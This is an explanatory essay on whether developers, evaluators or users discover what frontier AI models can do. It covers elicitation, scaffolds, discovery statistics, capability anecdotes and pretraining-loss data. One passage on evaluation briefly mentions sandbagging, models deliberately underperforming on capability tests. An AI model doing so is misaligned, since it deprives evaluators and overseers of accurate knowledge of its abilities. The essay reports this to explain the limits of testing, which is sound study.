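# Who discovers what frontier AI models can do: developers, evaluators or end users

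## What it means to discover a model's capability

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program and answering a question about chemistry. A capability is a kind of task that a model can complete under a stated set-up, whether or not anyone, including its developer, knows that it can. People disagree about who is best placed to find the capabilities that nobody yet knows about.

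Developers, evaluators or users could discover a model's capability. Developers are the companies that train the models. Evaluators are outside bodies that test them, such as the research organisation METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Users are everyone who puts a model to work, including application builders, the people and firms who build products or tools on a model that someone else trained.

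### Why training produces abilities nobody specified

A programmer who adds a spelling checker to a word processor knows that the program can now check spelling, but developers who build today's AI models with deep learning don't learn what a model can do by building it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep-learning models learn from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. The developer builds a network of simple processing units and feeds it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes, so the weights come to encode patterns that nobody wrote.

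For a language model the goal of this adjustment is narrow. As Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes it, the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training lowers the average, over a very large body of text, of

−log p(next token | the tokens before it).

A model predicts the last line of a worked algebra problem better if it can do algebra, so training favours weights that give it that ability, even though the training formula contains no term for algebra, translation or law. Developers can watch the average prediction error fall, but they cannot tell from that average which skills caused the fall.

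Developers can anticipate some capabilities. After the first large training run, they train the model for particular skills, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, so they are not surprised when it can program. They can still be surprised by how far such training carries over to other tasks and by what else the model learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

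### From training to release

The first large training run, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only the developer's staff have access to the model at this point, and even they have a limited view of what it can do. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, its members can track how well the model predicts scientific or technical text during training and run benchmarks (standardised tests) on saved snapshots. But a benchmark may reveal little about an early model that has had no further training, and it remains hard to predict from snapshots what the finished product will be able to do.

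Post-training follows and shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers show the model selected examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. They also look for dangerous abilities, mainly hacking, autonomous AI research, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Comparing benchmark scores with those of an older model takes days. According to the Frontier Model Forum, closer tests of a particular dangerous skill took from a few days to a couple of weeks in 2025, and longer if testers found something.

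A company's own employees are often the first people to use a model for real work. This use inside the company, called internal deployment, often happens before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes it as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. People outside the company see very little of this stage. Employees bring tasks that nobody designed as tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods, staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Those failures were unwanted behaviour, not newly found skills, but a test suite can also miss a skill because its designers did not think of the situation in which it would appear.

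Outside testing has no fixed place in the sequence, and a developer may share a model with selected testers while its own evaluations continue. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that AI companies have for some time brought in outside researchers to assess capabilities and look for safety problems the companies missed. Developers decide what evaluators can see, and the range of access they grant has recently widened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. They can receive model snapshots, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six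 that will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal deployment.

These arrangements mostly cover whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, not what unknown abilities models might have. They also have gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

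On release, the public gains access to the model through a chat product or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can study and retrain the model. Each user sees only their own results, but the developer can gather feedback from all users, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments. For most outsiders, the main record of the earlier stages is the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests and known risks.

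### The tested object is a model in a set-up

So far "the model" has been shorthand for a set of weights plus the setup used to test them. Someone has to choose a prompt and decide which tools to attach and when to stop, and these choices change the result.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. For example, a model that gets a problem wrong may solve it when the prompt also includes two solved problems whose method it can follow. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation.

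A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in many steps. GeneGPT, for example, connects a language model to online genetics databases so it can look up a gene instead of relying on what it learned in training. Lin reports that GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

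The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during a task, which limits how long it can work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the value of extra text with a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system that answered straight away gave "sugar cube". Another wrote out its reasoning, considered a pencil and a candle, and arrived at "coffee bean". (Developers train systems of this kind to reason at length, so the additional text was not the only difference.)

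Lin concludes that evaluators should measure the whole deployed configuration, including the human workflow. The best evidence for including the workflow comes from medicine. In a 2024 randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the model had an ability from which the doctors using it gained almost nothing. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Comparing results between trials gives weaker evidence than comparing them within one, but both trials used the same model.

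The weights still matter. A weak model will fail at hard tasks in any scaffold, and anyone comparing two models needs to hold the set-up fixed. "This model can do X" is a reasonable shorthand for "some feasible set-up exists in which this model does X", but nobody can try every feasible set-up.

It is not always clear whether a method elicits a capability or teaches it. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 refuses certain political questions or gives official answers to them. Some independent groups trained it further on factual answers to those questions, and the resulting variants answered them, but the training may have supplied the facts. Other groups located the parts of the network most associated with censorship and removed them, and reported that the model then answered while largely keeping its benchmark scores. This is much better evidence that the original weights already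 held the information, because nobody had given the model the answers.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If a capability claim means that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, then one real success proves it. The tester still has to rule out that the model saw the answer in its training data, made a lucky guess, or worked with a person who supplied the difficult step.

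Failures are weaker evidence, because they show only that these attempts did not bring the ability out. If 100 independent attempts all fail, a true success rate above about 3% is unlikely, since at 3% the chance of 100 straight failures is 0.97¹⁰⁰, a little under 5%. But that bound applies only to the set-up tested, and a different prompt or tool would need its own test. Even a low success rate can matter. At 1%, someone who can make 500 attempts and recognise a correct answer has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one.

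Developers know that tests can underestimate a model. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results from simulated threats, because they may reflect the design of the experiment, and notes that better prompts or tools may make new abilities accessible months after launch. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Some test teams therefore keep versions of a model with weakened refusals, leave a margin for better techniques, or treat a result as valid for a limited time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the elements developers' policies share, an intention to test without underestimating the model's full capabilities, though such an intention is difficult to verify.

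A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to bring the ability out if it existed. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can do some task. If the tests would catch the ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would catch it only three times in ten, a failure lowers it to about 41%. Nobody observes this detection rate directly, and much of the argument about capability testing is about how high it is.

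### Four events that people call discovery

Suppose a model can spot forged invoices from small oddities in their layout. The ability first occurs when the model flags a forgery, perhaps in a user's chat or in an automated run whose output nobody reads. An accountant recognises the ability when she sees the answer and realises it was not just luck. Someone measures it by assembling a few hundred invoices, some of them forged, and counting the model's hits and false alarms. Someone makes it usable by connecting the model to payment software and having a clerk check whatever it flags.

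Different parties can be responsible for each of these, and the order can vary. An application builder may ship the invoice tool before anyone has measured how often it errs. A developer's logs may contain the first occurrence months before an outsider recognises it. Competing claims to have discovered an ability therefore often refer to different events. A company that had a high benchmark score and a user who got the first useful result can both say that they were first.

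Developers' assessments of dangerous capabilities look for abilities that their safety policies specify in advance. This is a sensible way to measure known dangers, but testers are unlikely to recognise an ability that nobody thought to list. The medical trials show that measuring an ability is also different from making it useful. Researchers had measured GPT-4's diagnostic skill in the first trial, but doctors needed a new procedure to benefit from it.

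### Two meanings of capability overhang

Writers on AI often call unused ability a "capability overhang", but they use the phrase for two different things. Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, used it for abilities that nobody had found yet. He was writing about GPT-4, a model from the rival developer OpenAI, in issue 321 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, shortly after the model was announced. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do or how it could be misused, and that people would learn what it could do over the following years through "a process of collective discovery".

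OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical person uses them for. At least some people know about these abilities, but most people do not use them. OpenAI estimates the gap by comparing heavy subscribers with typical ones, who use about a seventh as much of the models' reasoning. It concedes that this does not measure the most the tools can do.

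Finding undiscovered abilities requires more searching and better elicitation. Putting known but unused abilities to work requires training, better products and changes in how people work. An ability can move from Clark's overhang to OpenAI's as soon as someone recognises it, and can then remain unused for years.

### Three answers

Some people think users and application builders discover what a model can do, because they bring it more kinds of problems than any test team could invent. Others think developers know first, because they train, test and work with the model before anyone else has access. Advocates of independent evaluation object that users rarely measure what they find, and that developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know private. These groups disagree about facts, mainly how much the first tests miss and whether tests can still measure the strongest models. They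 also disagree about what it takes to turn a discovered ability into productivity, and what developers should disclose and to whom.

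## The case that users and application builders find out

Much of the case that users discover what models can do comes from people who train them. Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and later co-founded the rival developer Anthropic. At a conference in early 2023, he recalled that OpenAI's staff had found abilities in GPT-3 that they had not anticipated, including speaking Italian and programming in Python. They learned that it could also make websites in JavaScript only after its release, from a user's tweet. He concluded that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to find some of what a model can do.

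*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes that remark from a press report. Amodei has confirmed part of the story elsewhere. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he named Python programming as what really surprised him about GPT-3. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he called models "very unpredictable" and said that developers grow them more than they build them. He also meant the "million people" remark as a warning that a developer could train a model that is very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

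Clark expected a "collective discovery" of GPT-4's abilities because several improvements had arrived together. GPT-4 scored much higher than earlier models on hard benchmarks, could take images as input and could read far longer texts. Clark thought this combination had left its abilities largely unmapped, and called the applications visible in March 2023 "the comparatively dumb ones". Someone who wants to know how the model handles a long contract and a photograph of handwritten notes has to try the two together, and the number of such combinations grows much faster than any list of tests.

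Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote that training a model can be "more discovery than invention" and that staff often do not know exactly what will come out. Sanders was explaining why the company's release notes told customers so little, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. OpenAI had long wanted to describe how each model differed from the last, but did not want to give customers false confidence with a shallow account.

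Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, went further in a 2024 podcast from Stanford Seed, a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs in emerging markets. He said there is no secret instruction manual, though many people imagine one. According to Mollick, OpenAI has never thought about how its model could help a small-business owner in Sierra Leone, and nobody has tested it there, so the owner has to experiment.

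Sanders and Mollick were talking about what developers do not know, which leaves open who finds out. Amodei and Clark did say that capabilities are found through public use, but in Amodei's own story OpenAI's staff found the Italian and the Python, and the user found only the websites. Part of Mollick's argument is also out of date. In 2024 he could say that companies had no secretly better models than the ones they sold, but in August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described results from a research version of Claude that the company had not released, so outsiders could not explore it. The point about Sierra Leone still holds, because a developer learns nothing about that business from having a better model in the laboratory.

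### Number and variety of attempts

Suppose a model has an ability that shows itself once in 10,000 suitable attempts. Write p for that chance and n for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the ability at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every 10,000 attempts on average. A test team that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, and a team that makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. If Amodei's million people each tried once, they would see about 100 successes on average, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible.

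The chance depends heavily on how many attempts are suitable. If only one conversation in 1,000 concerns the kind of task in question, a million conversations contain 1,000 suitable attempts, and the chance falls back to 10%. A large number of users therefore helps most with finding abilities that bear on common tasks.

Real attempts are also not independent. People copy each other's prompts, use the same chat product and give up at the same point. Suppose that only one phrasing in 100 can bring the ability out, that it does so once in 100 tries, and that every other phrasing always fails. The average over all phrasings is still one success in 10,000, but the chance of seeing the ability now depends on how many different phrasings people try:

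| Total attempts | One phrasing throughout | Ten phrasings, used equally | A new phrasing every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |

Users' advantage over developers is the variety of their prompts. Millions of people bring different problems and phrase them in different ways, and nobody has to think of those problems in advance. The number of prompts gives users no advantage, because developers can run a million automated attempts whenever they like. Repeating one prompt a million times also reveals hardly more than repeating it a thousand times.

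People also differ in how persistently they prompt a model. In July 2026 Anthropic published prompts that its researchers had used to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. One of them, which Willison (2026) reproduced, included the complaint that models assume a problem is "impossible to solve so they don't try" and need a lot of prompting. In others, the researchers told the model not to switch to a different target and reminded it that the aim was to beat existing methods. The work produced an attack that, according to Anthropic, halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. A thousand users who stopped when the model first declared the problem hopeless would, in effect, have made the same failed attempt. In this case the persistent prompting came from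 the developer's own staff, so persistence and expertise are not unique to outsiders.

For an ability to become known, somebody also has to recognise a success and report it. If each of n suitable attempts succeeds with probability p, and a user who sees a success recognises and reports it with probability r, the chance that the world learns of the ability is 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ. With a million attempts and p at one in 10,000, that chance is 63% if r is one in 100 and about 10% if r is one in 1,000. Success is easy to recognise when the user can test the answer, for example by running a program, but harder when a correct legal argument looks much like the confident wrong ones that the model also produces. Automated tests detect nearly every success, but only on tasks for which somebody has already defined success.

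### Knowledge that stays with the user

The arithmetic assumes a large number of random attempts by users. Users' attempts are better than random, at least in their own fields, and two older ideas from the study of innovation explain why.

In "Learning by Using", a chapter of *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that some properties of a complex product come to light only through long use. Aircraft were a main example. An airline learns how long an engine can safely run between overhauls by running engines, and the manufacturer cannot work this out from the design. Some of this learning leads the manufacturer to change the product, while some changes only how people operate the product they already have. Both happen with language models. A developer can train the next model on a skill that users found valuable, and a user can get more out of the present one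 by asking differently.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, explained in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) why such knowledge often stays where it arises. He defined the stickiness of information as the cost of moving it elsewhere in a form the recipient can use. When that cost is high, people tend to solve problems where the information already is. An accountant could try to write down for a developer which oddities in an invoice matter, which suppliers always format things strangely and what a false alarm costs the firm, but it is easier for her to try the model herself. Language models make this easier still, because she can describe the task in ordinary words without having to learn to program.

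Application builders have the same advantage with their own problems. Cognition, the company behind the AI programming agent Devin, first saw Devin do a real job in late 2023, according to Contrary Research. After struggling for hours with a server that would not work, the team gave the problem to Devin, which found and deleted a faulty system file they had overlooked. The story comes from an investor's report, and Cognition has an interest in telling it, but it fits von Hippel's argument because the fault was on the team's own machine, they knew what they had already tried, and they could see at once that the server worked.

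Sticky information is expensive to transfer, but a developer with enough money can pay accountants, doctors and lawyers to write test problems. Developers will do this for large, well-paid professions long before they do it for a clinic in rural Kenya or a trade with a few hundred practitioners, so users' advantage should be greatest in the settings that are least profitable to study.

Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and von Hippel compared central and local discovery in medicine in *The Major Role of Clinicians in the Discovery of Off-Label Drug Therapies* (2006). They took 29 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998 and searched for new uses that appeared over the next five years. They found 143, traced the first report of each, and surveyed the people who wrote those reports. Practising clinicians had found 82 of the uses, or 57%, in their own practice, independently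 of drug companies and university research. Company or university researchers had a part in the other 61, so the drug companies' own share was at most 43%.

A drug is like an AI model in that its maker studies it closely for a few purposes and then releases it to people who have many others. But the comparison overstates how likely AI users are to discover new abilities. Doctors have long training, see the outcome in the patient and publish in journals that other doctors read. A drug company also has less reason to look for new uses, because it must run costly trials before it can market one, while an AI developer can advertise a new ability the next day. Finally, a drug stays the same for decades, while AI developers replace their models within a year or two, often before users have explored the old one.

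### What users found in GPT-3

The website story probably comes from a demonstration that the programmer Sharif Shameem, who had early access to GPT-3, posted in July 2020. He described a page layout in plain English, and GPT-3 returned working code for it. He had given the model a few examples of the format he wanted. GPT-3 had then been available for about a month, only to an invited group far smaller than a million. A group that size was enough because it included someone who built web pages and thought to ask for the code.

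Amodei's account is better evidence than most stories of this kind. Outsiders who announce a new ability usually cannot know whether the developer's staff had already seen it. Amodei, a former executive at the company, said that they had not, and this admission did not reflect well on the company.

Step-by-step reasoning took longer to discover. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better at arithmetic if they had a character explain each step. Few researchers paid attention. Google researchers published the first systematic study of such "chain-of-thought" prompts in January 2022, well after GPT-3's development, as Matuschak notes. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that just adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word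 problems raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 on one standard set from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Players recognised this ability about two years before researchers measured it. Developers then built it into their products by training models to reason at length without being told to. Without a benchmark, the players could not say how large the effect was or where it stopped. The researchers who had benchmarks had been running them for two years with prompts that hid most of what the model could do.

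### The factoring records of September 2026

RSA is a widely used encryption scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and cryptographers still use them to judge how large a number people can factor. The 250-digit RSA-250, factored in 2020, was the record until Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, obtained the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026.

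Lu used a known method, the general number field sieve, which finds two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target N. N then divides x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), and unless x and y are related in a trivial way, x − y shares a factor with N. For N = 91, 10² and 3² both leave remainder 9, and 10 − 3 gives the factor 7. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a 260-digit number, so the program first chooses suitable polynomials, then collects billions of partial relations in a stage called sieving, and then solves a huge system of equations to combine the relations into two squares.

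Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) summarises Lu's technical account. Lu started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program, and moved its heaviest stages to graphics processors (GPUs). Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs. Sieving produced about 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and the final system had about 656 million rows. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, more than three quarters of them for sieving, and cost an estimated $414,000. Lu estimated that the new code cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known software.

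That saving made the record notable. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, said RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation and called it feasible but "not exactly low-hanging fruit". A tenfold saving on the stage that needs the most computation more than offsets that increase.

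Sixteen days later, on 19 September, Stephen Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factors of a 270-digit, 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with Claude. Weis worked at Anthropic and, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, used idle GPUs. He too had the model adapt existing factoring software, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, as Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Lu's run took a little over 13 GPU-years. Lu had published the technical account ten days before Weis's announcement, so Weis may have followed Lu's lead, though he could equally have started already.

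An application builder's engineer therefore publicly achieved this before a developer's employee did. Lu was an unusual user, however. In 2019 he had found a factor of a Mersenne number (one less than a power of two) with more than 25 million digits, so he knew the field and its software, and he had access to hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Nobody ran the same project without agents, so the contributions of Devin, the GPUs and Lu to the tenfold saving can't be separated. The two records show that an expert with current agents and a large stock of spare GPUs can do this work, but not that an agent could do it alone or that either man would have failed without one.

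Most exploration by users is on a smaller scale. The mathematician Brian Lawrence used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to implement the quadratic sieve, an older factoring method, for a single consumer graphics card. He wanted to know how large a number he could factor in about a minute and how much of the work he could hand over to the agent. His results, which set no records, give a specialist's view of what the agent can do alone and where it needs help, on a task that is unlikely to be in any benchmark.

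Another outside example came from pure mathematics in 2026. Filip Stappers gave Claude a problem about loops in a network on which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working for weeks. Claude found a construction that covered half the cases, and Knuth proved that it worked and wrote it up as *Claude's Cycles*. Other people using language models had dealt with the remaining cases by the time of a Hacker News thread titled *Further human + AI + proof assistant work on Knuth's "Claude Cycles" problem* (mean_mistreater, 2026). Knuth posed the problem and confirmed the answer, and no developer could have done either as easily.

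### Selected stories and false reports

People tell stories about users' discoveries because they are surprising. Users post about the new abilities they find but usually don't mention their many failed attempts. When a developer's staff find an ability before release, the company announces it as a product feature, and hardly anyone remembers it as a discovery. A collection of anecdotes will therefore overrepresent users' discoveries, even if developers make more.

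Similar accidental discoveries happen inside companies. In work that Anthropic described in August 2026, an employee told an unreleased research version of Claude to make a real attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it unexpectedly improved a longstanding lower bound on the proportion of those zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. (An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed later in 2026.) Users are thought to make discoveries in the same way, through open-ended and slightly unreasonable requests that bring out something nobody was looking for, but this employee had a better model than any user did.

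Users also report abilities that do not exist. Early in 2023 many people believed that ChatGPT could open web pages, because it produced plausible summaries when they gave it a link, but it had no internet access. Willison (2023) warned about this and about the related mistake of asking a chatbot about itself. Google's Bard, for example, had given users the false answer that its training data included Gmail. In both cases users mistook a convincing answer for a success. The problem grows with the number of users, because a million people will also come across many lucky guesses and convincing errors.

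A much larger false alarm followed in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces it in part to an app developer who posted on 28 November about rumours that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, the size in common use. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people, and the story spread. The paper Anthropic released two days later concerned a different kind of cryptography and posed no practical threat. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the September record.

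The rumour was wrong about RSA but right that the companies knew something. Although the public discussed the subject more loudly, the developers made the discoveries. According to the writer Zvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the official warnings that urged organisations to change their encryption in early December.

Observers also sometimes miss AI's role in a result. The first account of RSA-260 in Scientific American reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, partly because Lu had joked about doing the work with paper and pencil. The technical account a few days later showed that Devin agents had helped throughout. Multiplying the factors together confirms that they are correct but doesn't show how they were found, so readers have to rely on the account of whoever found them.

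Counting who discovered each new use would settle more than further anecdotes can, but nobody appears to have done this for AI models. Researchers could adapt the drug study's method by choosing a set of models and a period, listing the new uses that appeared, tracing the earliest report of each and asking the people involved. The tracing would be harder than in medicine, because doctors can report new uses in journals, while the first sign of a model's ability may be in a private chat or a developer's internal messages. There is also no agreed unit to count. "Can write websites" might be one ability or 50, so whoever drew up the list would have a large influence on which group was credited with the most discoveries.

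## The case that developers know first

Developers examine a model before anyone else does, and outsiders can't use some of their methods even afterwards. If these advantages are large enough, users and evaluators mostly rediscover what developers already know.

### What developers have and outsiders lack

A developer keeps the training records, so its staff know what text went into the model, which skills they rewarded and how each saved snapshot scored. When the model solves a hard problem, they can search the training data to see whether the solution was already there, which outsiders usually cannot do.

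The developer can also change the weights, so it can build on an ability that its staff notice. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that it trained later models to reason step by step because GPT-4 could make good use of such reasoning. Players of AI Dungeon had noticed the same ability in GPT-3, but they could only use it through prompts. Outsiders can retrain models whose weights are public, but the strongest models' weights are not.

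Developers also have better models than they sell. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a chart Anthropic published in December 2026 includes three internal models, from August, September and November. Anthropic had released none of them, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Outsiders learn that such a model exists only when the developer chooses or is required to report it.

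Developers also have an advantage in computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. An outsider would pay $48,000 to match the median for 20 working days.

All this use gives OpenAI a good deal of information about what its agents can do. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An overall benchmark score would hide those differences. But the tasks all come from AI research, so OpenAI can learn little from them about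 how the same agents would do in a tax office or a clinic.

### What pretraining loss can predict

Of all the training records, developers watch pretraining loss most closely. It is the average prediction error that training lowers. OpenAI measures it on text it keeps out of the training data, currently part of its own codebase, and calls the result log-perplexity. For a log-perplexity of L, in natural logarithms, e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40%, and a model at 0.76 would reach 47%.

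According to OpenAI, these small changes went with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, the company's models became far better at mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Developers can often see such a change coming in a general way, since, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes, loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

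Developers cannot predict from loss which abilities will arrive. Pachocki, who is well placed to know, writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more "transformative" ones between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today".

Part of the reason is that a large improvement on rare tokens barely changes the average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the decisive step in a hard argument, and that a new model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 1% to 50%. This would be an enormous improvement for someone who needs such arguments, but it would lower the average loss by only ln(50)/100,000, or about 0.00004, which is too small to notice on a chart that runs from 0.99 to below 0.8.

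Smooth progress can also produce an ability that seems sudden. If a proof needs 50 correct steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Someone who tracked only finished proofs would see almost no successes and then many, and could not tell from the average loss how many steps the next interesting problem needs.

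Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. The difference is largely due to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives more of Kaplan's figures.

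| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of these models, but o1 and o3 both scored higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

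Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much of the improvement in open-weight models is not explained by their loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's index score from its loss and release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and differences across such a wide range are easier to predict than differences between two models of similar size. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models.

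He also tested a common complaint about OpenAI's chart, that measuring loss on code makes recent models look better than they are because they are trained on more code. His result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text or a mixture instead.

The loss record is still valuable to whoever holds it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one, if the trend holds.

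Outsiders had to infer the cause of the acceleration from public hints, but OpenAI's staff did not. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled with pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

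A developer can know early that its next model will be much better, and often why, but its staff have to try the model on tasks to find out what it is better at.

### What OpenAI found in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place n points in the plane. In a square grid with spacing 1, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid does better. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each interior point has 16 others at a distance of √65 grid steps, so if that distance is scaled to 1, a large grid has about 8n pairs. Larger grids can use numbers with still more such decompositions, and Erdős obtained about

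n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, for a constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction places n points so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs are at distance 1, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever larger number systems in which many more differences have length 1, then projected the points back onto the plane.

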